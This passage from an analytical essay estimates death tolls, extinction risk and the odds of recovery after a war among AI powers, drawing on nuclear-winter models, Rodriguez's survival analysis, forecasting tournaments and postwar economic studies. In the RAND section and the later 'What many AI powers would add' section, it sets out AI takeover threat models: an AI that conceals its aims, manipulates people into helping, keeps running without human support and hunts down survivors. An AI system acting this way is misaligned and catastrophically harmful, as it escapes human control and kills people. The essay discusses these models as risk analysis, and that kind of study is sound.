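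The committee also proposed more realistic war scenarios for future studies. The largest involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the Rutgers team's largest scenario. Some earlier researchers had assumed that countries would fire all their weapons, but the committee thought they would more likely fire about half, at a mix of urban and other targets. It also asked for a coordinated comparison of many models using the same starting assumptions. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027, according to Ross.

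Deaths are best estimated separately for wars with and without firestorms. A commenter on the forum post *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* argued against averaging the Los Alamos and Rutgers results, because one group simulated a firestorm and the other didn't. It makes more sense to estimate how many firestorms a war would cause and then how much soot they would lift. The commenter noted that Nagasaki had no firestorm, but that about a hundred firestorms might be enough for a serious nuclear winter.

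### How many people food and trade could save

By the Rutgers team's figures, there would be enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot if countries shared it equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now fed to livestock. In theory, then, the 2.5 billion deaths the model projects with that much soot would come from failures of distribution.

With 150 million tonnes, there would be too little food to feed everyone, however it was shared. Even if households wasted nothing and people ate half of the livestock grain, the world would have only about 29% of its 2010 food calories. By rough arithmetic, sharing that food perfectly would keep 35 to 45% of people alive, compared with 24% if trade stopped. To feed everyone, new sources would have to supply roughly half of the calories the world used to eat.

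Resilient foods are meant to fill this gap. They include seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from wood or straw, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. In *Civilisation resilience*, the career-advice group 80,000 Hours considers unusual crops such as algae likely to be feasible in a nuclear winter, and cites the work of David Denkenberger, who believes everyone could be fed. The group gives no estimate of the lives saved and acknowledges that research on recovery is scarce. The Rutgers team thought these foods could save many lives if the production systems were already running, but doubted that people could make all the necessary changes by the second year.

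One objection to these plans is that war would destroy the cooperation they need. The United States and Russia are major food exporters, and both would lose most of their harvests. Other exporters would have good reason to keep their food. Even in 2020, when the world had plenty of food and no great war, more than 700 million people were undernourished. Gas-fed protein also needs factories, electricity and pipelines that the war may have destroyed.

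This objection applies to some measures more than others. A government can slaughter livestock and ration grain without anyone else's help, and neighbouring countries might keep trading after global trade had stopped. These measures would therefore probably reduce deaths, though by much less than in a model with perfect sharing. A world of many AI powers might have more surviving governments able to organise food supplies, but food might also have to cross more borders.

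### An engineered pandemic

The number of people a pandemic kills directly depends on the share of people infected and the share of infected people who die. If a disease infected 60% of humanity and killed 2% of those infected, it would kill 1.2% of humanity, or about 100 million people. If it killed half of those infected, it would kill 30% of humanity. A full estimate also includes deaths from the breakdown of hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries as workers fall ill or stay at home.

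Neither share is known for a pathogen that doesn't yet exist. Even for the 1918 influenza, historians' estimates range from about 17 million to 100 million deaths. People change their behaviour when they see others dying, which slows the spread, and governments might develop a vaccine in time to save much of the population. Calculations that assume a constant infection rate leave out both effects.

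It would be very hard for one disease to kill 99% of humanity. Even if it killed everyone it infected, it would have to infect 99% of people, including some on islands and in remote settlements. Several diseases together could do it with lower death rates. Three that each killed about 80% of the people exposed to them would leave fewer than 1% alive (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%).

That calculation assumes that surviving one disease doesn't improve a person's chances against the next. It probably would, because people in the same isolated villages and well-supplied bunkers might escape all three. The death toll would then be lower than 99%. A breakdown of services could raise it, although hunger might be less of a problem than after a nuclear war, because the few survivors would have food stored for billions.

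### A long loss of electricity

When the grid fails, water pumps and sewage treatment stop. Refrigerated food and medicines spoil, and hospitals run out of fuel for their generators. After some weeks, the greater danger is that lorries can't refuel, so they can't bring food to cities.

Estimates of the resulting deaths are extremely weak. The one repeated most often is that 90% of Americans would die within a year. In 2008 a congressman described a novel with roughly this outcome to William Graham, who chaired an official commission on electromagnetic attack. Graham's reply that the figure was in the correct range was an expert's judgment of the story and did not come from a published model.

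Puerto Rico provides a real but much milder example. Hurricane Maria knocked out power across the island in 2017, and some homes had none for almost a year. The government first counted 64 deaths but later accepted an estimate of 2,975, based on how many more people died than usual. That is about 0.1% of the population, and the storm itself caused some of those deaths.

The difference between 0.1% and 90% comes largely from outside help. Ships and aircraft brought Puerto Rico fuel, food and repair crews from a country that still had electricity. If a whole continent lost power for a year during a war, far less help might come, and nobody has good evidence about how many people would die. Any estimate therefore needs a wide range and a stated assumption about how much aid would arrive.

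### The tolls of Cases A, B and C

The estimates below for the three cases use a world population of about 8.3 billion. The ranges are judgments based on the evidence above, not statistical intervals.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the example | 83 million (1%) | 5 billion (60%) | 8.2 billion (99%) |
| Range of deaths | 20 to 400 million (0.25 to 5%) | 2.9 to 6.6 billion (35 to 80%) | 7.5 to 8.29 billion (90 to 99.9%) |
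| Survivors across the range | 7.9 to 8.28 billion | 1.7 to 5.4 billion | 8 to 830 million |

Case A could easily become worse. The top of the range is about 5% of humanity, the share that might go hungry if food trade stopped for long, even without any change in the climate. If nuclear attacks on cities caused the 83 million deaths, they could also produce enough soot to starve a billion people in the Rutgers model. Case A therefore holds only if the war burns few cities or soot stays as low as Los Alamos expects.

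The range for Case B runs roughly from the scenario with 47 million tonnes of soot to the one with 150 million. A 60% death toll would correspond to around 100 million tonnes with no food trade, or to more soot with some successful rationing and new food. This range applies only if nuclear winter happens. If the same large war produced little high-altitude soot, the weapons would still kill about 5% of humanity, or 450 million people, and the loss of power and trade would kill more.

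In Case C, a small change in the percentage killed greatly changes the number of survivors. If 99.9% of people die instead of 99%, the death toll rises by less than 1%, but the number of survivors falls from 83 million to 8 million.

### Common errors

In the largest war in the Rutgers study, explosions kill 360 million people, less than a tenth of the number who could starve. Counting only immediate deaths can also understate the harm from cyberattacks. An attack on a power grid may kill almost nobody on the first day, so commentators may call it minor.

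People who know about famine often make the opposite mistake and treat the worst case as the expected one. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that members of the National Academies committee urged researchers to focus less on extremes and more on the range of possible outcomes. To use invented figures, if a large nuclear war has a one in three chance of causing a winter that kills 60% of humanity, and otherwise kills 10%, the expected toll is about 27%. That average is useful for comparing policies, but it is a poor guide to what survivors would face, because neither outcome kills 27%.

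Deaths during a long recovery are also easy to overlook, because most models stop after a few years. Some causes would add few deaths. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that ozone damage from a war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century. With 150 million tonnes, there would be about 17,000 fewer skin cancer deaths than normal, because the soot would block ultraviolet light. Poverty would kill many more people. If Case B left 3.3 billion people alive and an extra 1% of them died each year from bad water, untreated illness and hunger, about 600 million more would be dead after twenty years.

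## Would the catastrophe escalate to extinction?

Case A leaves about 8.2 billion people alive, Case B about 3.3 billion and Case C about 83 million. The chance that the surviving population dies out, e, covers only the first hundred years after the war, because a population could dwindle for centuries. Later extinction without a recovery of technology is counted under r, the chance of recovery.

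To estimate the risk of extinction, some researchers ask what would kill the survivors of a catastrophe, others try to design a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive, and others ask forecasters for a probability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that any argument for extinction has to explain why people would fail to survive and adapt in every one of the many places where they live.

### What would kill the survivors?

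In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered three catastrophes and asked whether a collapse of civilization would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
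| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and a temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

In one sentence of her discussion of the 99.99% catastrophe, she calls extinction "fairly likely". A commenter suggested that this was a slip, and she calls extinction "fairly unlikely" in both her summary and her final judgment.

Rodriguez is optimistic partly because survivors would inherit food, fuel, tools, medicines and libraries, which they could use while they learned to farm and fish. How long the supplies lasted would depend on how many people shared them. She estimated several months to a year for a population in the billions. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, so spoilage would set the limit.

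In a later interview by Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she gave a much lower figure for large populations, saying that grain would last a week or two if half of humanity survived. The difference greatly affects how many of those four billion people would starve, but it affects the risk of extinction much less. Food that would last four billion people two weeks would last 80 million people, roughly the number alive after Case C, about two years.

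Past expeditions give some reason to doubt that people could learn to feed themselves in time. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or more members were fit and well supplied but died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. European explorers also starved in parts of Australia and Florida where food was plentiful. But one to two billion people today probably farm for their own subsistence, and they wouldn't need to learn. Rodriguez also found that a popular survival handbook contains almost all the knowledge that would have saved the explorers. Survivors with a handbook would still lack practice, but they would also have knives, lighters and plastic sheeting, and would rarely need the hardest skills.

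Radiation would probably spare large areas too. Rodriguez cites a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton nuclear war would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. American and Russian arsenals now total closer to 2,500 megatons, and scaling the estimate in proportion gives about 7.5% of the land. Most people live on a small fraction of the land, so the fallout could still kill an enormous number. Abandoned reactors might also melt down, but Australia has only one, and Chernobyl contaminated an area about a fiftieth of Australia's size.

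### How few people are too few?

The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people who could sustain and regrow a population. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000, provided there are enough of both sexes. As evidence that the number can be low, she points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Ashkenazi Jews have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. The example is much better evidence about inbreeding than about whether 350 people could survive alone, because those 350 lived among a far larger European population.

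Other estimates are higher. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Even 5,000 people would be only 0.006% of Case C's survivors, so the choice between these figures hardly affects e.

Whether survivors live in large enough groups matters more. Rodriguez calculated that if 800,000 people were scattered evenly in bands of ten, a band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another, while bands of a hundred would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Her calculation ignores mountains and oceans and assumes that people want to meet, but she thought that roads, rivers, hilltop fires and salvaged radios would bring many of them together within a generation.

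After a war with engineered pathogens, though, people might have good reason to stay apart. Isolation would protect a small group from infection but leave it too small to last, while joining a larger group could expose it to the disease. This was one of Rodriguez's two main uncertainties about the 99.99% catastrophe, along with whether she had underestimated droughts, epidemics and other natural shocks. She expected fear of infection to fade within years or decades, as the pathogen died out and the benefits of living together became clear. That is less certain if the pathogen can survive in animals, or if someone might release another.

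Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Between 99.999% and 99.9999% of humanity would have to die, far beyond the 99.9% at the top of the range for Case C.

### The arithmetic of many separate groups

Rodriguez used a toy calculation to show how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

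Extinction becomes much more likely if the same number of people live in fewer groups. If each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 45% (0.99^80) with 80 groups of 100,000 people and 92% with eight groups of a million. Rodriguez didn't believe that groups this large would be so fragile, since at least a few hundred people out of a million would probably find a way to eat.

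The same arithmetic helps explain her turning point. If 8 million people lived in groups of 1,000, each group would need more than a 99.99% chance of dying out for extinction to be more likely than not. That threshold falls to about 99.1% for 80,000 people and 92% for 8,000. A thousand hungry people facing droughts and epidemics without a doctor could plausibly have a 92% chance of dying out.

All of these results depend on the groups being independent. Add a 2% chance of one shock that kills every group, such as a disease that reaches all of them. With 800 groups, the chance of extinction becomes

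0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.02

so it rises from about 0.03% to about 2%, more than sixty times as high. With 80 groups, the same shock only raises it from 45% to 46%. When there are many groups, then, almost all of the danger comes from causes that they share. We would learn more about e by looking for those causes than by refining estimates of how one village would cope.

Nobody knows how hard life would be after such a war, and if it was harder than expected, it would probably be harder for everyone. Harsh conditions could therefore be a shared cause of extinction, even without a single dramatic event. Suppose there is a 90% chance of bearable conditions, in which each of 800 groups has a 50% chance of dying out, and a 10% chance of terrible conditions, in which each has a 99.9% chance. The average group then has about a 55% chance of dying out, and 800 independent groups with that chance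 would almost never all die out. But under terrible conditions there is a 45% chance that all 800 die out (0.999^800), so the overall chance of extinction is about 4.5%.

Rodriguez says that her calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are connected. She lists several possible connections, including a cold climate and the distrust that survivors everywhere might feel after what they had seen. She still considers independence a fairly safe assumption, because the groups would be far apart and transport and communication would have broken down. That assumption is reasonable for droughts and local epidemics, but much less so for weapons designed to spread.

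### What Rodriguez's result doesn't cover

The title of the interview by Wiblin and Harris says that global catastrophes "seem unlikely to kill us all". This is easy to misuse because it leaves out the conditions attached to Rodriguez's 2020 analysis, which set aside second catastrophes, centuries of stagnation and permanent dystopias. One commenter replied that these had been his main reasons for worrying about collapse, so he was only somewhat reassured. The analysis didn't address whether civilization would recover or whether survivors would be free, so it shouldn't be cited as evidence for either.

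She also described the work as a first step. The times she reports for its parts total 13 to 23 hours, including about an hour on whether scattered groups would find each other and another on natural disasters. She often relied on interviews and popular books. Her conclusion could still be right, but this research is a weak basis for a precise probability.

One commenter instead thought she was too gloomy about a pandemic that killed half of humanity, because the survivors could run the best half of the farms, oil wells and power plants. Another replied that frightened workers might stay home and let those systems fail.

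In the interview, Rodriguez considered a slower route to extinction, in which people survive at a low level of technology until an asteroid or supervolcano kills them. According to Wiblin and Harris, her best guess was that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. Humanity has already lasted at least 100,000 years, so natural disasters that could end it must be rare. But for most of that time nobody had nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, and survivors of a war among AI powers might still have both.

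### Trying to design an extinction

Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it. RAND published the result in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The team examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would want to.

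Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Pathogens were more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

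Ordinary global warming wasn't enough either, because people could move towards the poles. But the team found that a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Someone would have to produce them on an industrial scale without being stopped, which makes this an unlikely result of a war. A country fighting for survival would also have little use for a weapon that works slowly and kills its own people.

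The team thinks none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. It would need to operate without support because some people would survive the collapse of society, and the AI would have to keep hunting them.

This is fairly reassuring about a war between human governments, because each side wants to win and would normally stop killing once it had won, but it is less reassuring about a hostile AI that remains active. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that once people have lost control of an AI, they will probably never regain it, so the AI could keep trying for as long as it liked. For example, it could make some people kill others, or have a few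 build weapons under a false pretext.

The objection that an AI could take its time hunting down every survivor is strongest if a single AI has already won. An AI with powerful rivals can't assume it has unlimited time, and hunting the last villagers in Patagonia would use resources it needed for defence. Rivalry among AIs therefore gives survivors some protection, but they would lose it if one system defeated the others during the war.

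### Islands and other refuges

Isolated communities, which make it harder for the pandemic in RAND's scenario to kill everyone, are also the best reason to expect survivors after Case C. Wiblin and Harris discuss New Zealand, Tasmania, other Pacific islands and Chile as places that might escape the worst. Islands can close their borders to disease, and people on a coast can fish if their crops fail. Rodriguez cites models of a US-Russia war in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so New Zealand and Australia might still be able to farm.

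These places might not cope, despite their promising locations. A commenter on Rodriguez's post warned that migrants could overwhelm Oceania during a nuclear winter, since people would still have ships. The crops best suited to a colder tropics mostly grow far from there, so a tropical refuge might depend on seed shipped from a region at war.

There also need to be many refuges. Rodriguez worried that nearly all the survivors might gather in one part of Australia, where one group might use nuclear weapons against another without realising that the fallout would make the whole region uninhabitable. Very small communities can also lose skills when too few people learn them. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that some Polynesian islanders forgot how to build boats and were then stuck on their islands.

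Refuges reduce e more against some weapons than others. Distance protects people from bombs and fallout, and a quarantine protects them from a disease that needs human carriers. Neither offers much protection against drones that search for people, or against an enemy who deliberately brings the disease ashore.

### What forecasters expected

The largest attempt to estimate the probability of extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in 2023. About 170 people took part, roughly half of them experts and half superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours answering 59 questions, first alone, then in separate groups of experts and superforecasters,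 and then in mixed groups.

No one can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers well. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, says that a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. By Rodriguez's standard, some of these "extinctions" would leave enough people to recover.

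The table shows median forecasts for 2100. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast roughly shows how likely participants thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
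| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, was nearly ten times as likely to end in extinction. This fits Vermeer's analysis, because an AI, unlike a bomb, might keep killing people after the initial disaster.

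We can't use these ratios directly as values of e. They include disasters that kill everyone at once, while e concerns people who survive the first few years. They also cover every catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, so they are too high for Case A and may be too low for Case C. And dividing one of a group's medians by another doesn't give the ratio a typical member believed in.

The experts and superforecasters read each other's arguments for months and hardly changed their minds. In percentage points, the gap between their forecasts was widest for AI. For engineered pathogens the forecasts differed by a factor of 100, with experts giving extinction a 1% chance and superforecasters 0.01%. Hadshar reports that sceptics about AI stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. Others answered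 that AI could use many weapons and would need to succeed only once. Some also suggested that AI systems might fight each other for resources and kill people in the process, the route that matters most in a world of many AI powers.

Who took part may explain some of the gap. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so their general outlook may have influenced their answers as much as their knowledge of any particular weapon.

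The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together.

Very small probabilities are also hard to express. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction, answers in odds were about a million times lower than answers in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested that. Even a much weaker effect could make the ratios in the table several times larger or smaller.

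The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them a month before the release of ChatGPT. On 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Hadshar reports that a survey after the tournament also asked participants for their estimates if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, superforecasters raised their estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. These higher figures are more relevant to a war among AI powers, which assumes very capable AI from the start, but they don't account for how many actors would control it.

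### What many AI powers would add

The most obvious way the catastrophe could escalate to extinction is through a second catastrophe. Survivors of the first war may still hold weapons, and several governments may be rebuilding their arsenals. Rodriguez thought that people who could barely feed themselves would struggle to use weapons of mass destruction. A commenter on her post replied that survivors might regain access to such weapons before they regained treaties, stable governments or local law and order. He added that a partial collapse might be more dangerous than a complete one, since more of the equipment would still work.

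How long the danger lasts is therefore an important part of e. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year brought a 0.1% chance of a further attack that could kill everyone left. The total chance would be nearly 10% over a century, but about 1% if the danger ended after ten years because the weapons decayed or a peace held. The annual chance should be much lower in Case B, with more than three billion survivors in many countries, than in Case C.

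Continued fighting could also kill survivors without any such weapon. In 2020 Rodriguez expected that after a full collapse, survivors would fight violently over supplies until there was enough for everyone still alive. By 2021 she was more hopeful, telling Wiblin and Harris that looting and fighting are rare after hurricanes and tsunamis, and that most people gain more by growing food together. But survivors of a world war might not expect help to arrive, as hurricane victims usually do.

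People also fight for reasons other than hunger. Commenters on Rodriguez's post mentioned revenge, ambition and the security dilemma, in which two groups that both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will strike first. A war that had killed billions would give survivors many reasons for revenge. Even so, killing everyone with ordinary weapons would take a very long time. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, and a war that killed as many among 800 million survivors would leave more than 700 million alive.

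Pathogens released in series would be a worse threat, because isolation might not protect people from them. A community might stay hidden until the first disease had burned out, then come out to trade and be exposed to the second. Several hostile powers, each with its own stockpile, could cause this without anyone planning it. So could automatic retaliation systems, even after the governments that set them up were gone. The pathogens would still have to reach the most isolated groups, and each would spread less easily as travel declined.

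AI systems might also outlast the people they were fighting for. Most would stop when the electricity failed or a part broke, but a system that controlled power plants, factories and repair robots could keep running. It might attack survivors because it had never received an order to stop, or to take their land and machines. One of Rodriguez's commenters expected most of the extinction risk from war to come from much larger future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of engineered pathogen, and billions of drones that hunted people even in bunkers, all used in the same conflict. No country has such an arsenal, but cheap automated manufacturing would make one easier to build.

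Having many AI powers could help survivors as well. A country that stayed out of the war might use its own AI to detect new diseases, design vaccines and shoot down drones. This would protect others only if the country was willing to share and its systems didn't have the same flaws as the systems that failed elsewhere.

### A range of e for each case

These values are judgments, with a low, a middle and a high estimate for the first hundred years.

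| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Case B | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Case C | 1% | 5% | 25% |

Most states survive in Case A, so extinction would require a further catastrophe that the first war made more likely. The risk the world would have faced anyway doesn't belong in e.

For Case B, Rodriguez and RAND both support a value well below 1%. The high estimate comes from the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war, which put the probability of extinction at 1.9% of the probability of catastrophe. If only about a third of nuclear catastrophes were as bad as Case B, and all the extinctions came from that third, between 5 and 6% of those catastrophes would lead to extinction.

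Case C is much harder to judge. With 83 million scattered survivors, independent local failures could hardly kill everyone, so nearly all of e comes from shared causes such as further pathogens. The high estimate comes from a similar adjustment. If one in twenty engineered pandemics that killed a tenth of humanity went on to kill 99%, the superforecasters' 1.3% would become about 25%. That is probably too high for e, because it includes pandemics that leave no survivors. The low estimate assumes that the pathogens die out and no one releases more.

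A hostile AI that can maintain itself would need a separate calculation, because RAND's reasons for expecting survivors would no longer hold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an AI remains after Case C, and a 50% chance that it would then find and kill everyone. With the middle estimate of 5% for the other 90% of cases, e would rise to 9.5%, of which 5 percentage points would come from the AI.

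## What past wars and collapses show about recovery

Extinction is so unlikely in Case A that r, the next factor in the chain, matters far more. It is the chance that survivors regain roughly today's technology. Economists and historians have studied wars on this scale closely. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, three times the share in Case A, and most of the countries it ruined were richer than ever twenty years later. It is hard to tell how much of that recovery depended on conditions that a war among AI powers might remove.

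### Japanese cities after the bombing

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) tracks 303 Japanese cities that had more than 30,000 people in 1925. American bombers attacked 66 cities, killed about 300,000 people, and destroyed almost half of the cities' buildings and two-thirds of their productive capacity. The bombs destroyed half of the built-up area in the median target, but about 80% of the cities in the study, including Kyoto, escaped almost untouched.

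This unevenness made it possible to test whether the bombing had permanent effects. If the effects wore off, the cities that the bombing shrank should have grown faster than the others after the war until they caught up, rather than at the same rate or slower. Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth from 1940 to 1947 with its growth from 1947 to 1960. Because many things besides bombs affect a city's growth, they used only the part of the wartime change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings.

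For every percentage point of growth that a typical Japanese city lost in the war, it gained an extra 1.05 points by 1960. When Davis and Weinstein allowed for how fast cities had been growing before the war, the figure was 0.76 by 1960 and 1.03 by 1965. So a bombed city took about 15 to 20 years to regain its old place among Japanese cities. Reconstruction money explains little of this. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96%, and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Davis and Weinstein think location matters more, since advantages such as a good harbour survive a fire. In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, they found that cities typically even regained the same industries they had before.

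The recovery could simply reflect people going home, since deaths averaged only 1% of the population in the cities with casualties and most of the missing residents were refugees. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their prewar growth trends, even though the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Hiroshima took somewhat longer. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that trains were running in Hiroshima by about the second day and water pumps within a few days. The bomb had flattened the centre but spared the outskirts, and the rest of Japan's railway network still existed.

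The study measures each city's share of the population. If bombs had halved every city in Japan, the shares would have stayed the same and the study would have shown no damage. It is good evidence that a country rebuilds its damaged parts when other parts are intact, but it doesn't show whether a country recovers when everything is damaged.

### Bombed districts in Vietnam

Japan already had modern industry and educated workers. Poorer countries might fall into a poverty trap, in which people are too poor to save enough to replace what they have lost. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) looked for such traps in 584 districts. American aircraft dropped at least three times the weight of bombs on Indochina that the US Air Force had dropped on Europe and the Pacific in the Second World War. About 70% of the bombs dropped on Vietnam hit a tenth of the districts.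 In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed districts could mislead, because the United States might have bombed places that were going to be poor anyway. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. Foreign diplomats negotiated that line in 1954 and could have put it a degree further north or south. Districts near it suffered heavy bombing for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects.

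By this method, going from no bombing to average bombing raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by less than one percentage point, at a time when 41% of Vietnamese were poor. The plausible range runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Heavily bombed provinces may still have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but people's consumption there grew about one percentage point a year faster than elsewhere over the next decade.

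Several things helped Vietnam recover from the bombing. Much of it hit forests and farmland, which largely grew back. Up to half a million people in the North repaired roads and bridges during the war, and teachers kept classes going in small, scattered groups. Afterwards, the government favoured the damaged regions, and by 1985 the more heavily bombed provinces were receiving 50% more state investment per person than the others. Vietnam's government could collect resources in one place and spend them in another. A Case A war that left territory intact but broke up the state would remove that advantage.

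Poverty remained high in Quang Tri, which suggests that the heaviest bombing may have had lasting effects, though Miguel and Roland call this speculative. Because they compared districts within Vietnam, they also couldn't measure a loss that the whole country shared. In 2005, income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Some of that gap may come from the war, but some surely comes from policy differences, including Vietnam's years of central planning.

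Recovery looks worse in Laos, which American aircraft also bombed heavily. JPRI's *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that the legacy of the bombing held back economic growth and the movement of workers out of farming. Laos remains one of the world's poorest countries, and unexploded bombs still lie in its fields. In an earlier version of their paper, Miguel and Roland wrote that recovery can be rapid "under certain conditions" and cautioned that nobody had yet established how general the finding was.

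### Whole economies after 1945

Unlike shares of a total, national output shows whether a whole country recovered. At the start of 1946, German industry was producing about a fifth of what it had before the war. According to *The Audit of Defeat*, a history of the West German economy in those years, American officials forecast in 1947 that repairing the damaged homes in their zone would take about thirty years and restoring the prewar standard of housing forty to sixty. But West Germany's economy grew by nearly 8% a year through the 1950s.

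The officials had mistaken halted production for destroyed factories. Bombing and ground fighting destroyed about 17% of West Germany's industrial capital and seriously damaged only 6.5% of its machinery. *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) estimates that output fell by two-thirds in the year to mid-1945, mainly because the Allies had begun to bomb railways and power supplies. Factories survived but couldn't get coal. In 1948 output was only 64% of its 1938 level, although industrial capacity was 13% above its 1936 level. Refugees and returning soldiers had also increased the population by almost a fifth. Once coal and trains were moving again, West Germany had the machines and workers to raise output.

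In March 1945 Hitler ordered the demolition of German industry, but his armaments minister, Albert Speer, sabotaged the order with the help of factory owners. A war among AI powers might spare much less of what matters. Today the most advanced chips come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, and those factories depend on machines that only one Dutch company makes. An enemy trying to stop a rival's AI project would have good reason to attack them. Case A might therefore leave nearly all of the world's industry standing and still set back computing by a decade or more.

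Japan's output per person in 1945 was 47% of its 1940 level, according to *Lessons from the Japanese Miracle* (2015). Output then grew by about 7% a year and passed the 1940 level by 1956. Japanese firms could import technology from richer countries, and millions of farm workers could move to better-paid jobs in cities. If a war ruined the countries that lead in technology today, they could relearn only from each other or from countries that had stayed out.

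Eichengreen and Ritschl found little support for the economist Mancur Olson's argument that defeat broke up the interest groups that had slowed Germany's economy. Much of the prewar system of regulation and bargaining between unions and employers survived or soon returned, and they think this stability helped. Their work weakens the hope some people have that destruction clears away whatever was holding a society back.

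Elsewhere the results depended heavily on what happened after the fighting ended. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU (2019), most of the economies the war had shattered regained their prewar output within five years. But western Europe needed American dollars to buy raw materials, and American pressure to reopen trade between former enemies. Eastern Europe had lost 40 million people, and the populations of Poland and Czechoslovakia didn't recover until the 1960s. East Germany was cut off from its suppliers and its largest market, then lost skilled workers and thousands of firms to the West. The column calls that damage irreparable. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a study in which bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japanese ones had, while those in East Germany did not. Both halves of Germany had been bombed, so the difference must come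 largely from what happened after the war.

### The Black Death

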